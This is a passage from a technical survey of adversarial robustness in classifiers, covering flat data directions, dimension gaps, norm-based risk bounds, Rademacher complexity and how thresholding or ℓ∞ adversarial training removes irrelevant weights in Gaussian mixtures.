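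where a′ is the number of active neurons voting for the opposite class, as a share of all neurons. Melamed and colleagues estimate that training effectively stops once the smallest margin on the training data reaches about (log d)². For the training inputs with the smallest margins, the perturbation therefore grows only as a power of log d, while a typical input has a length of about √d.

The factor √(d/g) is close to 1 when nearly all directions are flat, so adding more flat directions barely reduces the perturbation's ℓ2 norm. But the perturbation is a sum of random vectors, so it spreads over more features as d grows, and the change per feature shrinks roughly as 1/√d.

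The proof requires g to be at least 32(m−1)·log(m²d). With 10,000 flat directions and 10 others, this allows at most 21 hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues call the requirement a technical limitation, and their experiments suggest that the effect is more general. They trained three-layer networks on MNIST images reduced to their 32 main directions of variation, and on points from a 28-dimensional sphere placed in 784 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made attacks at right angles to the data subspace harder, but had little effect on attacks within it.

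### Clusters that differ in the unused directions

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) argue in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that leftover weights are not the main cause of fragility. If a network fits every training example and training continues indefinitely, its weights keep growing in the directions the data occupy. The leftover weights in the other directions stay the same size, so their share of the total goes to zero. After enough training, the network's weights are essentially a combination of training inputs and don't depend on their initial values.

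This objection is correct for data that a network can separate perfectly, although training can take extremely long to reach that limit. It doesn't apply to Theorem 7, because the classes in the mixture overlap. The relevant weights therefore settle at a finite size, and the leftover weights' share of the total doesn't shrink to zero.

Haldar and colleagues therefore propose another source of fragility. Their data form several clusters, each with one label. An isometric (distance-preserving) map places the k-dimensional signal in a d-dimensional space, and the difference g = d−k is called the dimension gap. Each cluster also receives its own random shift, with standard deviation τ in each of the d coordinates. All points in a cluster share that shift, so they barely vary in the g unused directions, but the clusters have different positions there.

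The trained network puts weight on these shifts because they help it fit the labels. Haldar and colleagues call these weights "volatile biases", since within a cluster they only add a constant to each neuron's input. They prove that the network classifies new points from the same clusters correctly with high probability, but that an attacker can flip its answers by moving inputs in the unused directions. For a fixed number of clusters, balanced between the classes, the required perturbation has

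- an ℓ2 length of order k/(τ√g) at most;
- an ℓ∞ size of order k√(log g)/(τg) at most.

The assumptions require τ² to shrink at least as fast as k/d. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, the ℓ2 bound levels off at around √k as the gap g grows, while the ℓ∞ bound falls to zero as √(k·log g/g), nearly the 1/√(d−k) rate of Theorem 7. For attacks within the signal's k dimensions, neither bound goes to zero.

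The data do vary somewhat in these unused directions, through shifts that identify the clusters and therefore predict the labels. A rule that used the shifts could be accurate on ordinary data. Haldar and colleagues count the perturbations as unnatural because their reference rule is human judgement, which they assume ignores the shifts. If the reference were instead an optimal rule for the data, some of the same perturbations might justify a change of class.

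In simulations with k = 100, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed to reduce accuracy to 10% fell and levelled off as d grew, as the bounds suggest. Small initial weights and weight decay helped only slightly, which fits the theory because the fragile weights came from the shifts, not from initialisation. This also explains why Melamed and colleagues found a larger benefit on data without shifts.

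Haldar and colleagues also widened the gap in real images. They added grey borders to MNIST digits, enlarging the images from 28 × 28 pixels to 34 × 34 and beyond, and trained a convolutional network on each size. Wider borders made the network easier to fool, and the same happened under ℓ∞ attacks with Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The border adds no information, so it must be responsible for the extra fragility. But the experiment doesn't show how, because a constant grey pixel has a nonzero value, so training changes its weight, and both leftover weights and learned biases could play a part.

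They then trained networks to tell dogs from churches in photographs of 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 320 × 320 pixels. The number of inputs rose from 12,288 to 307,200, but one estimate of the number of dimensions the images occupy rose only from 21 to 23. All the networks were about 99% accurate, but those trained at higher resolution were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. Tanay and Griffin had found no such effect when they enlarged images of digits for linear SVMs. The difference may arise because an SVM's ridge penalty removes weights from directions in which the data do not vary, although the images and classifiers also differed in many other ways.

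### When the variance is small but not zero

Real images vary at least slightly in most directions. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 directions contain 90% of the variance in MNIST's 784 pixels, and 153 contain 95%. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs, the numbers are 98 and 216. The data vary only slightly in the remaining directions, but enough to eventually determine the weights along them.

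Gradient descent can take a very long time to converge along directions in which the data vary little. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, analysed this for logistic regression on data with high variance in some directions and low variance in others. The loss curves steeply along the high-variance directions, so the step size has to be small, and each small step makes little progress along the low-variance directions. Convergence along those directions takes (σ_high/σ_low)² times as many steps, where σ_high and σ_low are the standard deviations. If the standard deviations differ by a factor of 100, training takes about 10,000 times as many steps. If the data do not vary at all along a direction, the weights never converge there.

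In their data, the low-variance features are useful. They give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely but overlaps between the groups, while the presence of a beak varies little but separates them. A classifier that has learned to use only wing length can already have a small loss, but it needs much longer to learn to rely on the beak. Until then, its boundary lies too close to many of the examples. Slow convergence leaves too little weight on an informative feature here, and too much weight on a useless one in Theorem 7.

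Haldar and colleagues tested this by training networks on ordinary images for far longer than usual. After 1,000 passes through the data with a second-order method, which takes larger steps where the loss is flatter, a network classified about 80% of MNIST images correctly under an ℓ∞ attack of 0.3, compared with 3.5% for an ordinary network in earlier work. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes with a standard method gave about 60% under an attack of 8/255. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, did not improve.

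The CIFAR-10 figure is surprisingly high. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* gives 60% as the best robust accuracy at this budget as of 2022 without extra training data, and reaching it required special robust training methods. Haldar and colleagues measured robustness with projected gradient descent, an attack that follows the gradient of the loss. When a network's loss is almost zero, this gradient can be too small to guide the attack, even if adversarial examples exist nearby. The results need confirmation with attacks that avoid this problem.

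### Why low-dimensional data can also favour robustness

So far, unused dimensions have helped the attacker. The earlier result from *Adversarial robustness for latent models* seems to conflict with this, because the optimal rule's robust error approaches its clean error as d/k grows.

In the paper's Gaussian model, a hidden vector z with k coordinates follows N(yμ, I), where I is the identity matrix, and the learner observes x = Wz for a d × k matrix W. (The paper also allows a further increasing function on each feature.) The data fill only k dimensions, so the other d−k directions are flat. The paper calls the difference between the two errors the boundary risk. For an attack with budget ε in an ℓp norm, with p at least 2, the optimal rule's boundary risk goes to zero if

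ε·d^(1/2−1/p) / s → 0,

where s is the smallest nonzero singular value of W, the least amount by which W stretches any hidden direction.

In the paper's main example, every observed feature has noise of variance 1 and W stretches all hidden directions equally, so s = √(d/k). For ℓ2 attacks, the condition becomes ε√(k/d) → 0, which a fixed budget ε satisfies as d/k grows. For ℓ∞ attacks, it becomes ε√k → 0, which doesn't involve d. Extra features therefore don't help against a fixed ℓ∞ budget, but the condition holds if k is fixed and the budget shrinks as 1/√d.

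Spreading the signal over more features of unit variance moves the classes further apart. If the running example's ten relevant dimensions are spread over 10,010 such features, the class centres are 139 apart instead of 4.4, although the clean error is still 1.4%. An ℓ2 attack of length 9.7 raises the optimal rule's error to only 2.9%, compared with nearly 100% in the original example.

This doesn't conflict with Theorem 7, because the paper's formula selects only one of the optimal rules, the one with no weight in the flat directions. Adding random initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives another rule with the same clean error of 1.4%. Its weights in the flat directions have an ℓ2 norm of about 1, so an attack of the same length, 9.7, aimed along them moves the score by 9.7, twice the score's average size, and flips about 99% of the answers.

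Another theorem in the paper covers linear classifiers in general and makes this dependence explicit. It multiplies the quantity that has to vanish by the ratio of the whole weight vector's length to the length of its part within the data subspace. This ratio is 1 if the classifier has no weights outside the subspace. If leftover weights outside it have a fixed length, the ratio grows as √(d/k), because the weights within the subspace shrink as the data vectors become longer. This growth exactly cancels the benefit of the extra dimensions.

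Low-dimensional data alone do not guarantee that every classifier without flat weights resists all attacks, because the condition on W must also hold. In the mixture of Theorem 7, W only appends zeros, so s stays at 1 and an ℓ∞ budget proportional to 1/√d fails the condition. The optimal rule is still robust there because it uses only k features. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Its proof ignores sparsity because it replaces the ℓ∞ budget with the larger ℓ2 budget that contains it.

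The paper also tested the optimal rule on artificial images. It fitted Gaussian models with 1, 10 or 100 hidden dimensions per component to MNIST zeros and sixes, and used them to generate new images for which the optimal rule is known. For one sampled image from each model, fooling the rule took perturbations of ℓ2 length 22.6, 11 and 7 respectively. With perturbations limited to length 12, the boundary risk over 1,000 images fell towards zero as the hidden dimension decreased. But the attacks were designed against a separate neural network, so attacks designed against the optimal rule itself could be more effective.

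Finally, the paper proves that a linear classifier can reach vanishing boundary risk even when W is unknown, if its weights exactly minimise the training loss under ℓ2 attacks. A weight in a flat direction doesn't improve the fit to any training example, but it increases the loss an attacker can cause. The minimiser therefore has zero weight in every flat direction, regardless of where training started.

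## Worst-case bounds: which norm of the weights limits adversarial risk

The exact error formulas apply only to Gaussian data, while worst-case bounds are less precise but hold for any distribution. Some of these bounds limit how much an attack can raise the loss of a single classifier. Others cover a whole class, such as all linear classifiers whose weights have an ℓ2 norm of at most 1. They limit how much worse any classifier in the class can do under attack on new inputs than on its training data.

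### How much an attack can raise the loss

Let z = y·wᵀx be the margin of a linear classifier on one example. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which rises by at most 1 when z falls by 1. An attacker with budget ε can lower z by ε‖w‖\*, so on average

loss under attack ≤ ordinary loss + ε‖w‖\*.

Theorem 9 of Suggala and colleagues gives both this upper bound and a lower bound. When the classifier misclassifies an input, z is zero or negative, and the logistic loss rises by at least 1/2 for each unit that z falls. Through these inputs alone, the attack adds at least half of ε‖w‖\* times the clean error to the expected loss.

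Suggala and colleagues conclude that adversarial training of a linear classifier essentially penalises the dual norm of the weights. We can check both bounds in the running example, where the ℓ∞ budget is 0.097, the margins are Gaussian and the losses are easy to calculate.

| | Optimal rule | Constructed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without an attack | 0.056 | 0.073 |
| Lower bound on the increase | 0.005 | 0.12 |
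| Actual increase | 0.04 | 5.5 |
| Upper bound on the increase, ε‖w‖₁ | 0.67 | 10.3 |

The upper bound assumes that the attack raises the loss on every example by the full amount. But the logistic loss is nearly flat at large positive margins, so an attack adds almost nothing to the loss on an example whose margin stays large. For the optimal rule, the bound is therefore about 18 times the true increase. For the constructed classifier, the attack pushes most margins below zero, and the bound is only about twice the true increase.

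The lower bound is proportional to the clean error, so it is weak for any accurate classifier. A simple alternative that is not in the paper is much tighter here. The logistic loss is always greater than −z, so the loss under attack is at least ε‖w‖\* minus the average margin. For the constructed classifier, this gives 10.3 − 4.8 = 5.5, almost exactly the true loss under attack.

A bound on the loss can still give a poor bound on the error. Each mistake has a loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the robust error is at most the loss under attack divided by 0.69. Substituting the upper bound for that loss shows only that the optimal rule's robust error is at most 105%, while the actual error is 2.9%. The dual norm is therefore more useful as a training penalty than as a certificate of safety.

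### Scores that are not linear

The gradient of a nonlinear score f(x) varies with x, so Theorem 8 of Suggala and colleagues replaces ‖w‖\* with the largest dual norm of the gradient within the budget around x, averaged over inputs. This works because the straight path from x to x + δ can be divided into small steps, each of which changes f by at most its length times the dual norm of the local gradient. For a linear score, the gradient is w everywhere, so the result reduces to the previous bound.

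The theorem requires f to be differentiable almost everywhere, but this condition is slightly too weak. A score that jumps from −1 to +1 at the boundary has zero gradient everywhere else, so the bound would wrongly imply that attacks do no damage. The result holds if f has no jumps, as in a ReLU network.

Theorem 8 gives another limit, which applies only to label-preserving attacks. These attacks can't raise the logistic loss by more than twice the largest difference between f(x) and the reference rule's answer g(x), which is +1 or −1. Suggala and colleagues infer that their risk favours classifiers that are either smooth or close to the reference rule. For a linear score on Gaussian inputs, closeness to the reference rule gives no finite limit, because wᵀx can be arbitrarily large while g(x) stays at ±1. This is true even of the optimal rule's own score, μᵀx.

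### A bound on label-preserving risk that says too little

Suggala and colleagues also bound the label-preserving risk itself in the Gaussian mixture. Part 3 of their Theorem 10 states that, for ℓ∞ attacks and σ = 1,

label-preserving risk ≤ Φ((ε‖w − μ‖₁ − (w − μ)ᵀμ) / ‖w − μ‖₂).

In the proof, both rules correctly classify an input of class +1. If an attack makes the classifier's score negative while the reference score stays positive, the difference between the scores, (w − μ)ᵀ(x + δ), must be negative. The bound is the probability that an attacker can make this difference negative.

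For the constructed classifier, w − μ consists only of the irrelevant weights. These have ℓ2 norm 1 and ℓ1 norm 100 and are perpendicular to μ, so the bound is Φ(100ε). With no attack, the bound is already 50%, although the true risk is zero. At a budget of 0.048, it is practically 100%, although the attack flips only about 48% of inputs. The bound is at least 50% at every budget, so it can never show that this classifier is safe.

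Multiplying the weights by a positive number changes this bound but not the risk, so we can choose the scale that minimises the bound. For the constructed classifier at budgets below 0.695, the bound falls towards the ordinary robust error as the weights grow. The robust error is always an upper bound on label-preserving risk, so the theorem gives no tighter limit here. It also can't be used to show that the optimal rule is safe. If w is twice μ, the bound equals the optimal rule's robust error, 2.9%, instead of zero.

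Like the proof of Theorem 6, this proof leaves out inputs that both rules misclassify. These make up at most 1.4% of inputs, and adding this amount to the bound corrects it. Vilucchio and colleagues' exact condition for consistent attacks is more useful because it correctly gives zero for the optimal rule.

### When robustness and regularisation are the same thing

Regularisation adds a penalty on the weights to the training loss. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) showed that, under two conditions, penalising the dual norm of the weights is exactly equivalent to training against an attacker when the loss is the hinge loss used by SVMs, max(0, 1 − z).

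- The attacker has one budget c for the whole training set, so the sizes of all the perturbations together can't exceed c.
- No linear classifier gets every training example right.

Under these conditions, the worst total loss the attacker can cause equals the ordinary total loss plus c‖w‖\*. The hinge loss never rises by more than 1 when z falls by 1, so a total budget of c can't add more than c‖w‖\*. The attacker reaches this limit by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, where the loss rises by exactly 1 for each unit that z falls. The second condition guarantees that such an example exists, whatever the weights are. Without it, all the margins could be well above 1, and a small attack would then add nothing.

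This theorem requires training data that is not linearly separable, although Suggala and colleagues describe the result as holding "under separability conditions". In the running example, training sets of up to 10,000 examples fail this requirement, because a linear classifier can fit any labels on Gaussian data with more features than examples.

In adversarial training, every example has its own budget ε, so n perturbations can total up to nε. Setting c = nε and dividing by n gives the earlier upper bound, an average penalty of ε‖w‖\*. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too pessimistic because such budgets allow the worst disturbance on every example at once. With a shared budget of c = ε, the average penalty is only ε‖w‖\*/n. Equivalence in their sense therefore doesn't mean that a lightly regularised SVM can withstand an attacker who perturbs every new input.

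An ℓ2 penalty on the weights corresponds to disturbances measured in the ℓ2 norm, and an ℓ1 penalty to disturbances measured in the ℓ∞ norm. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) points out that the SVM's tuning parameter therefore sets both the strength of the penalty and the total disturbance the attacker is allowed.

Xu and colleagues used the equivalence to explain why regularised SVMs do well on new data. They treat the test examples as perturbed copies of the training examples, so a classifier trained to withstand perturbations should also do well on the test examples. The more common explanation is that the penalty restricts which classifiers training can choose.

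### Measuring how well a class can fit noise

The Rademacher complexity of a class of classifiers measures how flexible the class is by how well it can fit noise. Suppose we replace the labels of the n training examples with coin tosses (+1 or −1) and choose the classifier whose scores agree best with them, where agreement is the mean of the toss times the score. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this best agreement over the coin tosses.

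For losses between 0 and 1, a standard theorem states that with probability at least 95%, every classifier in the class satisfies

test loss ≤ training loss + 2 × complexity + 4.1/√n,

where the complexity is that of the losses. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, applied this theorem to the loss on the worst perturbation of each example. They found that for linear classifiers the complexity under attack is never lower than the ordinary complexity. For weights with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W and ℓ∞ attacks, it is at least a constant times εW√(d/n). For weights with ‖w‖₁ ≤ W, the attack adds at most εW/√n, which doesn't depend on d.

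Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended this to ℓr attacks on weights with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, for any r and p. The complexity under attack is at most

ordinary complexity + εW·F/(2√n), where F = max(d^(1−1/r−1/p), 1),

and at least the larger of the ordinary complexity and εW·F/(2√(2n)). The upper and lower bounds therefore match up to a constant.

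F is the largest dual norm of any weight vector with ‖w‖ₚ = 1. An attack lowers the margin on every example by the same amount, ε‖w‖\*. If the coin tosses include more −1s than +1s, classifiers with a large dual norm match them better. The mean of n tosses typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, so the attack lets the class fit noise by about ε/√n times its largest dual norm.

The table gives F for 10,000 features.

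| Norm of the attack | Limit on ‖w‖₁ | Limit on ‖w‖₂ | Limit on ‖w‖∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Awasthi and colleagues recommend a penalty for which F is 1. Only the ℓ1 norm meets this condition for ℓ∞ attacks, but any norm from ℓ1 to ℓ2 meets it for ℓ2 attacks.

### Comparing ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits in the running example

A fair comparison of the two limits sets each just high enough to include the optimal rule, whose weights μ have ‖μ‖₂ ≈ 2.20 and ‖μ‖₁ ≈ 6.95. Using the same W for both would be unfair because a weight vector's ℓ1 norm is usually larger than its ℓ2 norm. The values below are for about 10,000 features and 10,000 training examples.

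| | ‖w‖₂ ≤ 2.20 | ‖w‖₁ ≤ 6.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary complexity | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| Upper bound on what an ℓ∞ attack adds | 1.10ε | 0.035ε |
| The same at ε = 0.097 | 0.11 | 0.003 |
| Share of its average margin that the constructed classifier keeps | 91% | 6.5% |

The attack adds about 32 times as much under the ℓ2 limit. This ratio is √(d/k) whenever the k relevant features are equally strong, so it falls to 1 if every feature is relevant.

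The last row shows how the ℓ1 limit discourages fragile weights. Any classifier can meet either limit if we shrink its weights enough, but this also shrinks its margins. The constructed classifier must lose only 9% of its margin to meet the ℓ2 limit, but 93.5% to meet the ℓ1 limit. Under the ℓ1 limit, a loss that rewards large margins would therefore be high for this classifier.

We can turn these complexities into a guarantee with the ramp loss. If it reaches 0 at a margin of ρ, the complexity of the loss is at most the complexity of the scores divided by ρ. Take ρ = 3 and choose the classifier within the ℓ1 limit that has the lowest training loss under attack. Its training loss is at most about 13%, because the optimal rule already achieves that. The complexity term adds 25 percentage points and the last term another 4, so the classifier's robust error is at most about 43%. For the ℓ2 limit,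 the complexity term alone exceeds 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. (These are new calculations from the published bounds.)

Even the ℓ1 guarantee is far above the 2.9% that the optimal rule achieves. The attack adds little to the complexity term, which is nearly all ordinary complexity. The bound is loose because it must hold for every classifier in the class at once.

### A small gap can hide a large error

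Rademacher bounds limit the gap between training and test performance, but a classifier with a small gap can still have a robust error near 100%. A classifier with all weights at zero, for instance, has no gap but is useless. In the running example, the plug-in classifier trained on 10,000 examples has a robust error of 93% on new inputs at a budget of 0.097, and a similar calculation gives about 85% on its training examples. The gap is only about 8 points because the classifier fails on most inputs in both sets.

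Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images with ℓ∞ adversarial training plus an ℓ1 penalty, repeating each setting ten times. The gap in robust error shrank as they increased the penalty, and the same happened with a four-layer network trained on all of MNIST. These measurements support the theory, but they do not show that the penalty lowered the robust error, because a strong enough penalty always closes the gap by preventing the classifier from learning anything.

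Yin and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on images with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels. The gap grew with the number of pixels, but their resizing method helps explain this. To keep each image's ℓ2 length constant, they replaced each original pixel with four pixels of half its brightness. A classifier that gives these four pixels equal weights needs twice the original ℓ1 norm to produce the same scores. The same ε can therefore change a score by twice as much, which is the scaling mismatch that Ribeiro and Schön pointed out.

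Schmidt and colleagues reported a large gap in practice on CIFAR-10. According to *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), later methods still left a gap of about 20 points, between 80% and 60%.

The theory is less complete for such networks than for linear classifiers. Yin and colleagues proved that limiting only how much the layers can stretch a vector's ℓ2 length leaves the complexity under ℓ∞ attacks at least a constant times ε√(d/n). They also proved a bound without this dependence on d for networks with one hidden layer and a limited ℓ1 norm in the first layer, but it uses a surrogate loss, which is easier to compute than the loss under attack and never smaller. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* correctly objects that bounds of this kind don't limit the robust gap, because they compare the robust test error with the surrogate loss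 on the training data, which can be much higher than the robust training error.

Awasthi and colleagues avoided the surrogate, but their general bound for networks with one hidden layer grows with the square root of the number of features times the number of neurons. Choosing a suitable norm for the weights doesn't remove that growth.

### The best norm depends on the data

For ℓ∞ attacks, both papers favour an ℓ1 limit. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that this advice is incomplete because it ignores how large W has to be. They assumed that some linear rule classifies every input correctly even under attack, and bounded the robust error of the classifiers with the largest margin under attack. The next table shows how their bounds grow, without constants and a common factor of 1/√n. A vector is dense if nearly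 all its entries are of ordinary size, and k-sparse if only k of them are.

| True weights | Inputs | Margin measured with ℓ1 norm of w | Margin measured with ℓ2 norm of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-sparse | Dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| k-sparse | k-sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |
| Dense | k-sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| Dense | Dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd |

The sparse mixture is closest to the first row because its irrelevant features contain noise. With k = 10 and d = 10,000, the bounds are about 30 + 10ε for ℓ1 and 316 + 316ε for ℓ2, so the ℓ1 bound is smaller even without an attack.

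The second row resembles the mixture with flat features. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 bounds are similar without an attack, but under attack the ℓ2 bound gains a term that grows with the number of flat features. If the true weights are dense and the inputs are sparse, the ℓ2 norm is the better choice even against ℓ∞ attacks.

These comparisons assume that some classification rule is always right, which is false for the Gaussian mixture because its classes overlap. They also rely on upper bounds, and a lower upper bound doesn't prove a lower error. Exact calculations for high-dimensional data avoid the second problem. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) does such calculations for adversarial training, where an earlier paper had covered ℓ2 penalties. It notes that these calculations often describe real datasets well, despite their simple assumptions about the inputs.

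### The norm that the training algorithm chooses

Training can favour a particular norm even without an explicit penalty. Many weight vectors may fit all the training examples, and the algorithm determines which one training produces. Tsilivis and colleagues studied this implicit bias in adversarial training.

They considered steepest descent, a family of methods that take the step that reduces the loss fastest for a given step length. Measuring step length in the ℓ2 norm gives ordinary gradient descent, and measuring it in the ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time. They proved that if some linear classifier withstands the attack on every training example, adversarial training with the exponential loss and very small steps approaches the robust solution that is smallest in the norm used to measure the steps.

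Among the weight vectors that count as solutions under the training attacks, gradient descent therefore tends toward one with a small ℓ2 norm, even when the attacks are ℓ∞-bounded. As in Ribeiro and Schön's regression, a solution with a small ℓ2 norm can still have a large ℓ1 norm.

The way a model represents its weights also affects which classifier gradient descent finds. Tsilivis and colleagues wrote each weight as the difference of two squares, u² − v², and trained u and v instead. This diagonal network can represent the same linear classifiers. But a small change in u changes u² in proportion to u, so weights that are already large move faster than weights near zero. Gradient descent then tends to concentrate weight on a few features, much as an explicit ℓ1 penalty would.

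In simulations with Gaussian data and no attack, gradient descent, coordinate descent and the diagonal network had similar gaps between training and test accuracy. Under ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent had the largest gap. In image classification experiments with deep networks, Tsilivis and colleagues found evidence that the choice of algorithm affects robustness more as the perturbations grow.

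## Training methods that remove the irrelevant weights

Gradient descent tends to spread small weights over the irrelevant features, even when it trains on ℓ∞ attacks. We can derive the best weights from the robust-error formula. In the sparse mixture, simple methods get close to them with a few hundred examples.

### The best rule against ℓ∞ attacks

With σ = 1, a linear classifier's robust error under ℓ∞ attacks is Φ(−R), where

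R = (wᵀμ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂.

The best linear rule is the one with the largest R, and we can find it in three steps.

1. Feature j contributes w_jμ_j − ε|w_j| to the numerator. The weight should have the same sign as μ_j, which makes the contribution |w_j|(|μ_j| − ε).
2. If |μ_j| is at most ε, this contribution is never positive, so the best weight is zero.
3. For the remaining features, R is largest when the weights are proportional to |μ_j| − ε, because a dot product divided by the length of w is largest when the two vectors are parallel.

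The best rule therefore shrinks each entry of μ towards zero by ε and sets entries with absolute value below ε to zero, which statisticians call soft thresholding. The largest R equals the length of the shrunk vector, so the lowest robust error is Φ(−‖shrunk μ‖₂).

Irrelevant features have μ_j = 0, so they get no weight at any positive budget.

In the running example, a budget of 0.097 shrinks each relevant entry from 0.695 to 0.598, which leaves a vector of length 1.89. Its direction doesn't change, so the best robust rule and the optimal rule for clean data are the same here.

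The two rules differ when some features are weaker than others. Dan and colleagues simulated a mixture with 50 features and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. One feature had a mean of 0.1 + r and the other 49 had a mean of exactly 0.1, so the best robust rule uses only the first. The plug-in weights converge to μ and keep all 50 features. The plug-in classifier's excess robust error levelled off above zero as the training set grew to 12,800 examples. With r = 0.5, the error formula gives a limiting robust error of 37% for the plug-in classifier, compared with 31% for the best rule.

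Dan and colleagues also give a version for any norm, which simplifies a 2019 theorem by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal. Let z be the point closest to μ among all vectors within the budget. The best weights are μ − z, and the lowest robust error is Φ(−‖μ − z‖₂). (With correlated noise, the weights and distances also involve the inverse of the noise covariance matrix.)

No nonlinear classifier can do better, because an attacker can subtract z from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. This moves the class centres from ±μ to ±(μ − z), and even the optimal rule for the new mixture has error Φ(−‖μ − z‖₂).

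The table applies the result to a mixture with μ = (3, 1, 0.2) and a budget of 0.5.

| Norm of the attack | Best weights | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | (3, 1, 0.2) | 0.08% |
| ℓ∞ | (2.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.54% |
| ℓ2 | (2.53, 0.84, 0.17) | 0.38% |
| ℓ1 | (2.5, 1, 0.2) | 0.35% |

Only the ℓ∞ rule removes the weakest feature. The ℓ2 weights are parallel to μ, so they give the same answers as the optimal rule for clean data. The ℓ1 rule caps the largest weight.

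### How much data the best rule needs

Dan and colleagues turn this result into a training method. It estimates the mean and the noise covariance from the data, finds the point z for the estimated mean, and computes the weights from the difference between that mean and z. They prove that the method's excess robust error is of order e^(−s²/2)·d/n, where s is the length of the shrunk mean, and that no method can do much better over all mixtures with the same s.

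The corresponding rate for clean error replaces s with ‖μ‖₂. In the running example, the two rates differ by a factor of exp((4.83 − 3.58)/2) ≈ 1.9, so near-optimal robustness should take about twice as much data as near-optimal accuracy. The plug-in classifier does far worse because the amount of data it needs for robustness at a fixed budget grows as d².

But this guarantee does not use sparsity, so the number of examples still has to grow in proportion to d. With 1,000 examples and 10,010 features, d/n is about 10 and the bound is not useful. The published method also requires inverting the estimated covariance matrix, which is impossible with fewer examples than features.

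### Thresholding the plug-in weights

A learner who knows that μ is sparse can do better by removing the small plug-in weights. The noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the largest of d irrelevant weights is typically about √(2 log d/n). Setting every weight below this level to zero removes almost all the irrelevant ones.

In the running example with 1,000 training points, the threshold is 0.136. The relevant weights are about 0.695, more than 17 standard deviations above the threshold. On average, 0.18 of the 10,000 irrelevant weights exceed it, so thresholding removes all of them in about five out of six training sets.

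| Method, with 1,000 training examples | Clean error | Robust error at ℓ∞ budget 0.097 |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in weights, all kept | 10.5% | nearly 100% |
| Weights below 0.136 set to zero | 1.4% | 3% |
| All weights shrunk towards zero by 0.097 | 1.4% | 3% |
| Optimal rule | 1.4% | 2.9% |

These are approximate calculations from the error formulas, not simulations or published results. The third row uses the soft thresholding of the best robust rule, with the attacker's budget as the threshold. About 23 irrelevant weights remain nonzero, but their absolute values sum to only 0.2.

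Even 1,000 examples are more than necessary. The relevant weights need to exceed the threshold by a few standard deviations, which takes about 110 examples with 10,000 irrelevant features and about 140 with a million. The required number of examples, n, grows only with the logarithm of d. If we keep the signal strength fixed and divide it among k relevant features, each feature becomes weaker as k increases, and the required n grows roughly as k log d.

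This simple thresholding relies on noise being independent across features. If the noise in a feature with no signal is correlated with the noise in a relevant feature, the optimal rule uses the first feature to cancel noise in the second. A method that selects features by class means alone would discard the first feature.

### Why ℓ∞ adversarial training acts like the lasso

Adversarial training can remove irrelevant weights without an explicit threshold. Suppose we train logistic regression on unlimited data from the mixture, with ℓ∞ attacks of budget ε. If the irrelevant weights are zero and the relevant ones have the right signs, the attack subtracts ε from the strength of every relevant feature, so training reduces to ordinary logistic regression on a mixture with weaker signals. Ordinary logistic regression converges to 2μ, so adversarial training converges to twice the shrunk μ, which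 makes the same predictions as the best robust rule. Making any irrelevant weight nonzero would increase the loss, because it would strengthen the attack without improving classification.

The most detailed results for finite training sets concern regression, where adversarial training resembles the lasso. The lasso, which minimises the mean squared error of a linear model plus λ‖w‖₁, sets many weights to exactly zero. Moving a weight from zero to a small value a adds λ|a| to the penalty, and the improvement in fit is also proportional to |a|, so the move lowers the total only if the feature correlates strongly enough with the remaining errors. A ridge penalty adds λa², which is negligible for small a, so ridge regression leaves almost every weight slightly different from zero.

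Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared the two methods. In regression, an ℓ∞ attack adds ε‖w‖₁ to each absolute error |e_i|, so adversarial training minimises the average of (|e_i| + ε‖w‖₁)². Multiplying out the square gives

mean squared error + 2ε‖w‖₁ × (mean absolute error) + ε²‖w‖₁².

For small ε, this is the lasso with a penalty λ of 2ε times the mean absolute error. On data about 442 diabetes patients, with ten measurements each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the two methods produced nearly identical weights as they varied the strength of the penalty.

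To set λ well for the lasso, we need to know how noisy the outcomes are. We don't need to know this to choose ε well, because the penalty in adversarial training grows automatically with the noise in the data. The square-root lasso, a variant that penalises the root of the mean squared error, has the same advantage. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, an earlier preprint by Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), explains that the square-root lasso is equivalent to training against an attacker with a separate ℓ2 budget for each feature across the whole training set, while adversarial training gives the attacker a separate budget for each example.

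The 2023 paper also gives the exact budget above which training sets every weight to zero. If we apply this result to classification by treating the labels ±1 as numbers to predict, the budget is the largest absolute plug-in weight. In the running example with 1,000 examples, it is about 0.74, which is roughly the budget at which the attacker can cancel every relevant feature.

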